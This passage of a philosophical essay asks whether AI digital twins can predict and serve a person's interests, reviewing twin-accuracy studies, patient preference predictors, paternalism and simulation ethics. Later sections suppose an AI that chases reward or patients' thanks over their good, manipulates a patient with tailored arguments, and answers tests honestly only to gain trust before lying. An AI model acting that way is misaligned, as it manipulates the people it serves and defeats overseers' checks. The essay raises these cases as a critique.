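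Because people don't always repeat their answers, researchers often divide a twin's accuracy by the person's test-retest consistency. The resulting score can overstate how well the twin captures the individual, because it includes matches that could be made without knowing anything about her. Suppose the violinist answers 100 questions and gives the same answer to 80 of them two weeks later. If her twin matches 72 of her original answers, its raw accuracy is 72% and its adjusted score is 72/80, or 90%. If always giving the most common answer would match 60, a method that uses no information about her would have an adjusted score of 60/80, or 75%. The twin matches 12 more answers than that method, which is 60% of the 20-answer gap between the method and her own consistency.

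Here is the same calculation for Park and colleagues' survey results:

| Method | Raw accuracy | Divided by consistency | Share of the gap between the most common answer and consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% | below 0% |
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Basic facts about the person | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
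| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

In 2024, Park and colleagues first reported that AI twins matched people's answers 85% as often as those people matched their own answers when asked again. That is much less impressive if a method that ignores the person can get about 75%. The ratio can also exceed 100%, because if a person's answers vary, a twin that always gave her usual answer would match her more often than she matches herself.

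Still, two-thirds of the gap is a good result, and the interviews clearly gave the model some information about each person. That information helped to predict what else people would say, but not what they would do in games where they decided how much money to share or whether to trust a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations with interviews and surveys were wrong about these choices by 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for everybody gave an error of 0.28, and people differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21.

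### New questions for the same people

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia et al., 2025) is a public dataset for building digital twins of individual people. It contains 2,058 Americans' answers to about 500 questions, collected in four rounds that took an average of 2.42 hours per person. Early twins built from it were 72% accurate, which is 88% of the participants' own consistency when asked again.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then gave these twins a much harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies, on subjects such as hiring by algorithm, privacy and sharing false news, and 1,784 of them took part. The researchers scored 164 outcomes for accuracy and correlation. Accuracy measures how close the twin's answer is to the person's. For example, if the person's answer is 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin's is 6, the accuracy is 0.833.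 Correlation measures whether people with higher answers also have twins with higher answers.

| What the model had | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| The question only | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 basic facts about the person | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| The person's full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Hundreds of answers about a person's personality, abilities and spending did not make the twin significantly more accurate than 14 basic facts did. The answers did improve the correlation, but at 0.197 it was still low, about the same as the correlation between height and intelligence.

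Peng and colleagues explain how digital twins can get better at ranking people without getting closer to each person's answer. Suppose two people with similar backgrounds rate how little control they feel they have, and their answers are 2 and 4. Twins built from basic facts might both say 3, so each is wrong by one point. Twins built from full records might say 3 and 5, which are still wrong by one point each but show which person feels less in control. A company choosing whom to send an advertisement might be satisfied with a correct ranking, but the violinist's surgeons wouldn't be, because they have only one patient and don't need to compare her with anyone else.

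Changing the model made little difference. The best version used GPT-4.1 with the randomness in its answers turned off and reached a correlation of 0.232. Neither GPT-5 nor Gemini 3 Pro did better.

### What is particular to one person

The newest large analysis of these twins is by Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*. They separate what a twin gets right about people in general from what it gets right about one person. Suppose the violinist says that her work matters to her 90 out of 100, when the average answer is 60. Her answer might break down like this:

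- 60 is what people say on average.
- 5 is there because she gives higher answers than most people to nearly every question.
- 23 is there because she cares unusually much about her work, and would say so again next month.
- 2 is noise, which would be different next month.

People in Twin-2K-500 answered some questions twice, so Ahn and colleagues could estimate how large these parts usually are. After they subtracted the average answer, 38.8% of the remaining variation was noise, only 6.4% came from people's general tendency to answer high or low, and 54.8% was stable and specific to the question, like the 23 points for the violinist's work.

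The twins recovered about a tenth of that question-specific part. A person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of it, so most of it is predictable in principle. The small amount the twins recovered was specific to the individual, because it almost vanished when Ahn and colleagues paired each person in the new studies with somebody else's twin.

They also compared the twins with a simple rule that predicts the average answer for everyone. The rule was more accurate than the language model in all four datasets they examined, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. In Twin-2K-500, it reached 92.6% of people's own consistency, compared with 89.0% for the twins. The comparison slightly favors the rule, which uses other people's real answers to the question, while the twins must estimate what most people would say. But the twins also did badly when Ahn and colleagues disregarded their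 errors about the average. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the twins then accounted for 5.7% of the variation between people, including noise.

Part of the error comes from the models rather than the records. An ordinary statistical method, trained on other people's answers to each question, explained 15.35% of the variation using the same Twin-2K-500 records, compared with 5.28% for the language model. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) describes a similar failure with moral choices. Showing language models 20 of a person's decisions about which patient should receive a kidney hardly improved their predictions of that person's other decisions. A small neural network trained on the same 20 decisions was right 82% of the time when people had to choose one patient, and 76% when they could also say they were undecided.

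Fine-tuning doesn't reliably fix this. In the new studies, it raised the spread of the twins' answers from 63% of the human spread to 93%, but the fine-tuned twins captured less of what was particular to each person.

These results look much worse than the two-thirds of the gap that Park and colleagues reported. The tests differ in several ways, and nobody has yet run both sets of twins on the same questions. Park and colleagues used a newer model and interviews. They also tested many attitudes that were related to the rest of the survey, even after they removed overlapping questions. Ahn and colleagues found the same pattern in their own data, where the twins did far better on ten questions about government policy than on the rest. A twin probably does well when its records contain something close to the question. If so, the violinist's twin could predict her views on arts funding from her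 other politics, but it would have little information about whether she would enjoy teaching unless somebody had asked her something similar.

### Where differences between people disappear

Twins tend to vary less than the people they represent. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the twins' answers were less spread out than the humans' on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Twins with a full record were also closer to a stereotype of the person, represented by a twin with just the basic facts, than to the person. On a scale from 0 to 1, they differed from the basic-facts twin by 0.132 on average and from the person by 0.252.

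Park and colleagues' simulations reflected the individual better when they were given more information about the person. Simulations given interviews and surveys agreed with the person 73% of the time and with a simulation given no information about the person 64% of the time. Simulations given only basic facts agreed with the person 61% of the time and with the no-information simulation 75% of the time.

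The models also make people's views more consistent with their ideology than they really are. People's attitudes had an average correlation of 0.26 with their political ideology. The correlation was 0.57 in simulations built from basic facts, and still 0.38 in those built from interviews and surveys. A real conservative may hold several views that are unusual for a conservative, and a simulation of that person is likely to replace some of them with more typical ones.

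Peng and colleagues' twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. Park and colleagues found that using interviews and surveys together reduced the gaps in accuracy by education and income, though the gap by religious attendance grew. The answers from Peng and colleagues' twins also showed more trust in other people, more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare, and more comfort with algorithms in hiring than the answers of the people they modelled.

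This matters for anyone whose priorities are unusual. Most mothers of nine-year-olds would presumably choose the operation. A twin biased towards the typical mother will tend to choose it too, and its answer will seem sensible to everyone, including the surgeons. It would be hard to tell whether that answer reflected what the violinist would want without her fear or what a more typical person would want.

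### Patients who cannot answer

Doctors would have the most obvious use for such predictions when a patient is unconscious. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor in 2014, before language models were widely used. Researchers would ask many people what treatment they would want in various medical situations, and record details such as their age, religion, education and values. When a patient couldn't decide, a statistical model would estimate what people like her tend to choose.

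This is a more exact form of general knowledge about people. It has a fair chance of predicting patients' choices as accurately as their relatives do, since always predicting the most common choice is already about as accurate. It would also make the same prediction for two patients who are both violinists of the same age and religion.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, proposed a version of the patient preference predictor for individuals in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024). They would fine-tune a language model on material the patient had produced, such as her messages and past decisions, and ask the model what she would choose.

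In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) objects that personalized patient preference predictors (P4s) face a dilemma. If the patient's writings show what she would want, her family and doctors can read them, with more context than a model preserves. If the writings don't show this, the model will give a plausible answer based at best on what similar people want.

The second half of this fits the evidence on twins fairly well. The first half seems too quick, because a lot of evidence falls short of a clear statement but still supports an inference. Park and colleagues estimate that their interviews contained a stated answer to about one survey question in ten, and gave some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. A daughter who has to decide by the evening can't read twenty years of her mother's emails for hints, but a model could find the relevant ones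 and show them to her, which might be more useful than its prediction.

*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, a reply to critics by defenders of the personalised predictor, points out that the predictor is meant for decisions with no single best medical option, where the choice depends on how the individual patient would weigh the risks and benefits. Those are the right cases to target, but they depend most on what is particular to one person, which digital twins have so far been worst at predicting.

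There is little direct evidence. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype. That figure means little without knowing how often the participants made the most common choice, as the stroke study in which relatives scored 96% showed. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* tested GPT-4 on 50 artificial patients, generated from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. Each artificial patient made 48 choices between two treatments that differed in expected survival, the chance of living a long time, health limitations and cost. GPT-4 saw some of a patient's choices and predicted others correctly about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues note in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* that results like this come from data in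 which patients' preferences were much alike, so it remains unclear whether the models can tell patients apart.

That 70% is not directly comparable with the 68% that human surrogates averaged, because the patients and the questions were different. A fair trial would have relatives and a language model predict the same choices by real patients who can still answer, with the most common choice as a baseline. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* says that research has yet to show whether AI predicts patients better or worse than surrogates do, and no trial published since seems to have settled the question.

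### Predicting a change of mind

The same article distinguishes between predicting what a patient now thinks about a future illness and predicting what she will think once she is ill. This distinction matters more for the full-information account. Nearly all tests so far measure the first kind of prediction. They compare a twin's answers with what people say today, so a twin of the thirsty drinker would be scored as correct for asking for the poisoned glass.

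*Simulating Values* tested forecasts for a whole population rather than for individuals. GPT-4o was given the history of 17 attitudes in the General Social Survey up to 2021 and asked to forecast the results for 2024. Its forecasts were wrong by 4.8 percentage points on average, compared with 7.2 points for extending each trend in a straight line and 10.6 for using the historical average. The chapter's headline claim that the model did 2.2 times better than the baseline refers to the historical average. The model did 1.5 times better than the straight line, which is a stronger baseline.

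The forecasts also missed a drop in the reported share of Americans who see nothing wrong with same-sex relations. That share had risen from 11% in 1973 to 72% in 2022, and GPT-4o and both baselines predicted that the trend would roughly continue, but it was 55% in the 2024 survey. The author doesn't know whether attitudes really reversed or the survey's methods changed.

The author hopes to extend such forecasts until they show what humanity would value after long reflection. But attitudes can shift for reasons unrelated to reflection. One cause the chapter lists is generational replacement. When older people die and younger people with other views take their place, the average moves without anybody changing their mind. The 80% range for attitudes to same-sex relations is also oddly narrower for 2100 (22 points) than for 2030 (26 points), although the distant future should be harder to predict.

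Park and colleagues' five experiments come closer to Yudkowsky's procedure of changing one thing and running the decision again. In each, some people saw a different version of a situation, for example one in which harm looked more intentional, and the researchers measured how much this changed their reactions. The simulations predicted well which changes would have larger effects (a correlation of 0.92 across the five experiments). But even with interviews and surveys, they exaggerated the effects, typically by a factor of 4.9. If the same is true for the violinist, her twin might abandon its refusal on hearing about the teaching job, when the news would only make her hesitate. However, there were only five experiments, and these results are averages over a thousand people.

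Existing technology is enough to test whether twins can predict how a person will change their mind. Researchers could build twins of people facing a hard decision, record what each person thinks, and have the twins predict what each will think after several long conversations with people who have lived with either choice. The researchers would then ask each person again after the conversations. If people's willingness to have an operation rose by one point on average, adding one point to everyone's first answer would already look accurate, so the twins would have to do better by predicting who moved by three points and who didn't move at all. This would test only a few weeks of reflection, but if a twin failed, there would be no reason to trust its predictions about ten years.

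### Whether accurate prediction is simulation

A twin that passed such a test might still work quite differently from the person. The fullest argument about this concerns Centaur, a model of people in general. Binz, Akata and colleagues made it by fine-tuning a language model, Llama 3.1, on more than ten million choices by more than 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments (*Centaur*, 2024). In 159 of the 160 experiments, it predicted the choices of people it had not been trained on better than existing psychological models did. *Centaur: A model without a theory*, a critical response, also reports this result.

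A standard psychological model states a mechanism, such as people remembering recent rewards better than old ones, but Centaur doesn't. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) concludes that Centaur is on the way to a unified model of behaviour without cognition, because the same method would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, including data that no human produced. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that if researchers compare only outputs, a system that thinks and one that doesn't can get the same score. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports on a newer study suggesting that Centaur had mostly become good at memorising patterns.

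Some of the evidence against Centaur comes from its outputs. According to O'Grady (2025), in a news report for *Science*, critics found that it could recall far more digits than people can and respond with superhuman reaction times. A system that went through the same steps as a person would have the same limits. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports that when Centaur had to produce a whole series of choices by itself, its behaviour drifted away from people's in systematic ways. Centaur normally predicts a participant's next choice after seeing all of that participant's earlier ones, which keep correcting it. Simulating ten years of the violinist's life would require the unaided series, because there would be no real choices to correct it.

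Centaur's defenders mostly make a more practical claim. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) says that the data Centaur generates are often hard to tell from human data, and that researchers can use it to try out experiments cheaply. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents built theories from 50 experiments, each with 25 participants simulated by Centaur. The researchers then tested the theories on ten experiments with real people, and report that such theories can generalize to humans. These results are a good reason to use Centaur as a tool, and the model has probably learned something about how people decide, but the results don't show that it decides the way people do.

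Stich and Nichols's argument about mistakes suggests a sharper test: whether a system reproduces human quirks that it can't have read about. Peng and colleagues' twins seem to guess what a person would do from what they have read about psychology. People tend to stick with whatever option is already selected for them, and the twins showed this tendency strongly in a well-known experiment but not at all in a new version of it. They also tended to answer factual questions perfectly when the people they were modelling didn't.

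Park and colleagues' simulations also seem to predict people's answers without following their line of thought. Sometimes the model finds the answer in the interview transcript. Sometimes it draws an inference, for example that a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work, which anyone could infer without following the student's thinking. When Park and colleagues removed a random 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Replacing the transcript with bullet points of its facts lowered accuracy by less than a point. If the simulations depended on following a person's line of thought, we would expect these changes to lower accuracy more.

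The most direct evidence would come from the steps themselves. People could think aloud while they worked on a hard decision, and researchers could check whether a twin raised the same considerations, got stuck at the same places and dropped the same options. The twin's written reasoning wouldn't be enough, because a model can reach an answer one way and explain it another, much as the shoppers who preferred the garments on the right gave other reasons. Researchers would also have to change something inside the model, such as whatever represents the violinist's belief that nobody would hire her, and see whether the rest of its reasoning changed as hers does when she learns the truth. (Even then, they would still need assumptions about which of the steps express her values and which are mistakes.)

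Under the simulation requirement's definition, then, present twins look like predictive models that do little simulating. Whether that is a defect depends on how well they predict changes of mind. If a future twin predicted them reliably without anything inside it resembling the person's reasoning, it would be the shortcut that premise 3 rules out.

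## What to do when a simulation contradicts the person

Suppose the surgeons run the best model of the violinist that anyone can build, and it predicts that on reflection she would want the operation. They show her the result, and after thinking about it overnight she still refuses and says that more thought wouldn't change her mind. The surgeons have to decide whether to trust her answer or the model's prediction. If they trust the prediction, they still have to decide whether it entitles them to do anything. And if the model is very faithful, they may have wronged somebody by running it.

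### Telling an insight from a fault

When a simulation contradicts the person, it is hard to tell a surprising insight from a bug. A tester can check a program's arithmetic by hand, but nobody can look up what the violinist would conclude on reflection. The surgeons could ask her, but she has already answered. If they treat her answer as correct, they can never learn anything from the model that she doesn't already believe. If they instead treat it as one more mistake for the model to explain, nothing she says could ever show that the model is faulty.

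People often trust instruments on questions they can't check, and a defender can argue that we should trust a simulation in the same way. Astronomers trust a telescope's images of distant galaxies because they know how lenses work and because the same telescope shows the moon correctly. Nobody has a comparable theory of interests, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that a model could predict everything the violinist does and still mistake her fear for one of her values.

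It isn't enough for the model to be more reliable than she is, either. Suppose the model is right 95% of the time about what people would conclude on reflection, people themselves are right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. (These figures are invented.) On a yes-or-no question, only the model is right in 9.5% of cases (0.95 × 0.10), and only the person is right in 4.5% (0.05 × 0.90). So when they disagree, the model is right 9.5 times out of 14, or 68% of the time. The result depends heavily on how good people are at judging for themselves:

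| How often people are right | How often they disagree with the model | How often the model is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 23% | 83% |
| 90% | 14% | 68% |
| 95% | 9.5% | 50% |
| 98% | 6.8% | 28% |

The violinist may belong in the top row, since she has never faced anything like this. But the model's 95% would probably come from more ordinary decisions, so the model might also do worse than usual here.

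### Three checks and how they fail

Yudkowsky's general safety rule is to trust nothing until you have seen it work better than you do. The surgeons could try to follow it in at least three ways.

The surgeons could check the model's past predictions. Suppose it correctly predicted how 60 former players would feel ten years after losing the use of a hand. A model that is wrong one time in twenty would get all 60 cases right only about 5% of the time, so the surgeons could be fairly confident that this one is wrong less often than that, at least for similar people. To be equally confident that it is wrong less than one time in a hundred, they would need about 300 cases, each of which takes ten years. These cases also include only people who survived, because anyone who refused an operation and died left no later opinion to compare with the model's prediction.

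They could also see whether the violinist accepts the model's explanation. Suppose it tells her that she is terrified of the anaesthetic and has been calling her fear love of music, and she bursts into tears and agrees. She might have recognised the truth, or she might just have found the story moving, since people are poor judges of why they do things. A faithful simulation makes this problem worse, because an adviser could try a thousand explanations on the simulated violinist and give the real one whichever was most persuasive. As a safeguard, the same system could argue for refusing on another day. If she accepts whichever case she heard last, her agreement is not evidence that the explanation is true.

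Rejecting the explanation wouldn't prove the model wrong. Yudkowsky imagines showing the America of 2000 to people in 1800. He thinks even most abolitionists would have been disgusted by interracial marriage, and might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led to that. Their disgust would have been a poor guide to what they would think after learning more. He also thinks an AI that extrapolates humanity's wishes shouldn't argue with people or even show them its reasoning, because they should work out their own philosophies. That may be sensible for humanity, which has plenty of time. A patient with a week to decide needs to see the reasoning, because otherwise she can only trust the verdict or ignore it.

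Finally, they could wait and see whether she endorses the decision later. If she has the operation and is glad of it at fifty, that is weaker evidence than it seems, because people tend to make peace with whatever has happened to them. If she refuses, she won't be alive at fifty to ask, so this check can confirm only a recommendation to operate.

The check is even weaker if the adviser stays in her life. An AI that talked to her every day for ten years would have influenced what she read, whom she met and how she remembered her career, so it might also have taught her to be grateful. The surgeons could reduce this problem by sealing the model's prediction, keeping the AI away from her afterwards, and comparing her with patients who decided without an AI. Even then, finding that she was content years later wouldn't show that her original view was mistaken.

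Whichever checks they use, the surgeons must not keep changing the settings until they like the answer. Yudkowsky calls this gerrymandering. He would allow the programmers of his AI about three attempts, but says they should rethink their whole strategy as soon as the first one fails. He calls anyone who needs more than three incompetent. Even three is lenient for the surgeons, because if each setting were equally likely to favour or oppose the operation, at least one of the three would favour it seven times out of eight.

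### What a friend may do and what a genie may do

Even when the model passes every check, Yudkowsky has different rules for what humans and machines may do with such knowledge. He says a human helper shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept his answer, because humans extrapolate too unreliably and have an evolved tendency to meddle in other people's lives "for their own good". Yudkowsky allows for exceptions, such as parents and children. By this rule, the sister should accept the violinist's refusal.

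The two reasons for a friend to defer, poor extrapolation and the urge to meddle, don't obviously apply to a machine, which might extrapolate much better and have no such urge. Yudkowsky imagines a genie that warns Fred his wish is dangerous, but grants it when Fred tells it to stop its insolent backtalk and follow orders. He doesn't think giving Fred such a genie would help him, and he sees little moral difference between killing Fred this way and shooting him. Fred's insistence isn't enough to settle the matter for a genie, though it would be for a friend.

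It doesn't follow that a machine should overrule the violinist. The genie can protect Fred by doing nothing, whereas the surgeons would have to sedate a woman who was telling them to stop and cut the nerves in her arm. Yudkowsky also objects to protection at the cost of liberty. His example is the story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots keep people safe and out of pain but don't care about their freedom.

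His rule that an AI should act on warnings more readily than on recommendations doesn't settle the violinist's case, because the model's verdict is both a recommendation to do something drastic to her and a warning against letting her die. Acting on the recommendation would require very strong evidence, and acting on the warning would require less.

Yudkowsky says that even a successful extrapolation of humanity's wishes would have no moral authority, and he would have no obligation to change his opinions to match it. But he thinks it would be silly and dangerous to argue against your own extrapolated wishes, because you might talk yourself out of a good answer. If the same holds for one person, the violinist has a good reason to take the model seriously but no duty to obey it.

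### What is wrong with overruling her

Paternalism means interfering with people against their will for their own good. Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, argues that it is wrong because the paternalist substitutes her own judgment for the other person's, believing hers is better. In effect, she briefly tries to be that person. She usually avoids this if she offers him reasons and leaves the decision to him. But Cholbi agrees with the philosopher George Tsai that people can give reasons disrespectfully, for example by flooding somebody with arguments while pressing him to decide quickly. An AI that knew exactly which arguments would persuade the violinist could easily do this.

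Cholbi thinks some paternalistic acts are worse than others, depending on which of three powers they interfere with. In his example, a mother who is a recovered alcoholic deceives her adult son to stop him drinking. The last column applies the same idea to the violinist.

| Power | What it does | How the mother interferes | How the surgeons might |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Picks out which options are worth considering at all | Keeps him from ever learning why people enjoy alcohol | Never mention that she can refuse |
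| Discrimination | Weighs the options and chooses | Exaggerates the dangers of drinking | Exaggerate how painful the tumour will be |
| Satisfaction | Carries out the choice | Hides a drinking friend's invitation, after her son has decided not to drink | Hide an invitation to give a concert, after she has decided to have the operation |

Cholbi considers interference with recognition the most serious kind, because it determines what the person can weigh and therefore what he will try to do. It also shows the deepest mistrust. Hiding the invitation is the least serious, since the mother is helping her son do what he has already decided to do. A conscientious paternalist would interfere with the least fundamental power that is enough to achieve the aim.

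A large enough benefit can still justify paternalism, though the benefit has to be larger when the power is more fundamental. An act's other wrongs count separately from its paternalism. Cholbi suggests that tying someone to a chair to keep her from a dessert may be worse overall than lying to her about how it tastes, although the lie is more paternalistic. Operating on the violinist by force would override her choice and also be an assault.

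### Whose judgment the surgeons would impose

A defender of the operation could use Cholbi's account against him. If the model is accurate, the surgeons are acting on the violinist's judgment rather than their own, or at least on the judgment she would reach if she were calm and well informed. They are overruling only a fear that she would disown, which resembles pulling someone back from Mill's unsafe bridge. The defender can add that the violinist has a great deal to lose, since she can't change her mind if she refuses and dies. Cholbi notes that advocates of paternalism, such as the philosopher Sarah Conly, often point to how unreliably people reason. If the surgeons have good evidence that the violinist's reasoning has failed, it seems odd for them to act as if it hadn't.

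Cholbi replies that anyone's ability to reason can go wrong, so somebody who respects it only when it works perfectly doesn't respect it at all. He draws on the philosopher Ian Carter's idea of opacity respect. On this view, as long as people have a minimum of competence, our opinions of how well they reason shouldn't influence how we treat them, even when we can't help forming those opinions. Cholbi compares this to a judge who has to set aside hearsay. When someone falls below the minimum, others may act to protect or restore that person's ability to reason, but they still need a justification.

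On this view, the surgeons may already have done something wrong. It is hard to imagine a more thorough way to look behind someone's exterior than simulating her, so they should at least have asked her permission.

The defender also assumes that the surgeons added nothing of their own, but they chose which version of the violinist to simulate. If the calm version wants the operation and the version holding her instrument doesn't, and the surgeons follow the calm one, the decision is partly theirs. A conclusion she would have reached is also different from one she has reached, because if only the conclusions she would have reached counted, nobody would need to let her decide anything.

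Still, the argument seems strong enough to justify a short delay. Most opponents of paternalism would let a passer-by stop someone at the bridge long enough to find out whether they know it is unsafe. Similarly, the surgeons could keep the operating theatre free for another week, tell the patient plainly that they think she is frightened, and ask her again.

She could also settle the matter beforehand. Cholbi mentions Ulysses contracts, in which psychiatric patients agree in advance to treatment that may have to be forced on them later, when they are no longer competent. The violinist might agree, while she still trusts her own judgment, that the surgeons should follow the model if she panics, so that they would be carrying out her decision. But if she has only changed her mind and not lost her competence, it is much less clear that the surgeons should follow her earlier decision.

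Surgeons could also ask the model whether she would, on reflection, want anyone to force her. Yudkowsky intended his AI to shut down or replace itself if people's extrapolated wishes were that nobody act on those wishes. If the model predicts that she would rather die than be forced to have the operation, surgeons who trust it have to leave her alone. If it predicts that she would want them to use force, they would be relying on it both for the verdict and for permission to act on it, and the same fault could have produced both.

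### Knowing her interests without serving them

Even if the AI is right about the violinist's interests, it might have no inclination to serve them. A con artist may know exactly what would be good for his victim and use that knowledge to take her money.

A very intelligent AI would probably realise that its makers wanted it to help her, but it might not act accordingly. Its makers have to give it its aims before it is that intelligent, and if they make a mistake, the AI won't have a reason to care just because it later understands the mistake. Almost any aim gives an AI a reason to learn what people want, but very few give it a reason to want the same thing for them. Sotala may be right that an AI able to simulate people needs only a small addition to care about them, but somebody would still have to build the right one.

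In Yudkowsky's example, users press a reward button whenever an AI pleases them, and the AI may end up pursuing the reward and ignoring the users. A medical adviser trained on patients' thanks could have a milder form of the same fault. If it predicted that the violinist would be miserable for years after refusing but very grateful today to anyone who supported her refusal, it would support the refusal. A more capable version could use its model of her to find out what would make her thank it.

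This undermines the checks as well. A long record of good predictions shows that the AI can predict accurately, but not that it will report its predictions honestly when it has something to gain by lying. An AI with bad aims might answer every test question truthfully so that surgeons come to rely on it.

### Whether the surgeons can wrong the simulation

A model faithful enough to settle what the violinist would want may contain someone with moral status, meaning someone who matters for their own sake. *The Interests of Digital Minds* illustrates the idea with a small pyramid of pebbles. Someone who kicks over your pyramid may wrong you, but he doesn't wrong the pyramid, which can't feel pain and has no preferences to frustrate. Kicking your dog would wrong the dog, even if you gave permission. The question is whether a simulated violinist is more like the pebbles or the dog.

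In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom calls the mistreatment of minds inside a computer "mind crime". To predict how people would react to something terrible, an AI might simulate them in enough detail that the simulations suffered, and then delete them. Muehlhauser and Williamson raise a similar concern about their parliament of simulated versions of a person. If the simulations have to be reasonably accurate, whoever runs them may be creating "potential moral agents" and have responsibilities to them. Those responsibilities would exist even if the simulations were only moral patients, beings that others can wrong, and not agents responsible for what they do.

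Arbital, a reference site on AI alignment, points out that the harm depends on whether the simulation is a person, not on whether it is the same person it represents. A simulation of the violinist could be too inaccurate to help the surgeons and still be a woman who has lost the use of her hand.

Ten versions of her next ten years, each including 20 other people, would contain 210 simulated people and 2,100 years of simulated life. If they are all conscious, the surgeons would be putting ten simulated women through the loss of a career to advise the real one, and ending 210 lives when they switched the computer off.

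The more accurate a simulation is, therefore, the less likely it is to be permissible. The surgeons want to know what ten years without playing would be like for the violinist, and how she would come to see those years. A model that simulates them in detail is more likely to get this right, but it is also more likely to be someone who lives through them. If the simulation requirement is true and every sufficiently faithful simulation is a person, nobody can know her interests in a case like this without creating another person who has much the same interests.

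### Three ways out

One reply is to use a coarser model. Yudkowsky notes that he can imagine people, at least roughly, without creating any. A model could also represent many possible reactions as probabilities without running any particular one. But he concedes that a ban on sentient simulations might limit how accurately an AI could predict individuals. It might still be able to predict a whole population, for example by being 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of humanity would agree on something. That could be enough to make rules for everybody, but it wouldn't show which group the violinist was in. He also worries that such a ban could cause systematic biases, or prevent the AI from working out what people would think about certain moral questions, including which simulations count as sentient.

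Consent is another possible answer. Saad (2023) suggests in *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* that simulated tests might sometimes be more ethical than real ones because they could allow participants to consent. If the violinist sincerely agrees to the simulation, her copy will begin with a memory of agreeing. But the copy is the one who has to live with the result, so it should be able to withdraw. Suppose four of the ten copies ask to stop during the first year, and the other six are glad at fifty that they had the operation. Surgeons who looked only at the completed runs would see unanimous support, because the unhappiest copies had left. They could count the withdrawals but still wouldn't know whether those four would have changed their minds.

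Another problem is that a copy can't properly consent to staying in a simulation unless she knows she is in one, and knowing could make her useless as a model. She may not care about her simulated pupils, or worry about her simulated daughter, as the violinist would about the real ones.

The last reply is that simulated reasoning isn't conscious. A chess program compares moves without, as far as anyone can tell, feeling anything. Saad says it isn't clear that any existing computer technology is the right sort to produce consciousness, though he thinks a close emulation of a brain would be a stronger candidate. He thinks there is about a 60% chance that simulations containing at least tens of thousands of conscious minds will become feasible if technological progress doesn't stop in the next century. If they do, he thinks there is about a 40% chance that people will run thousands of these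 simulations without believing that anyone inside is conscious.

This reply works best if the surgeons only need to follow the violinist's reasoning, which is all the simulation requirement strictly demands. It works less well if her interests depend on how her life would feel. An unconscious model might still predict her feelings correctly, just as a doctor can predict pain without feeling it. But if it can do that, it is less clear why it would need to go through her reasoning. Some philosophers also think that a being with preferences can matter morally even if it feels nothing, and a simulation of the violinist would seem to have preferences.

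There is no settled theory of consciousness, so the cautious course is to simulate as little as possible. Simulating her as she changes one belief and reconsiders one decision would raise much less concern than simulating ten years of her life, but the surgeons also have the least need for such a short simulation while they can still talk to her.
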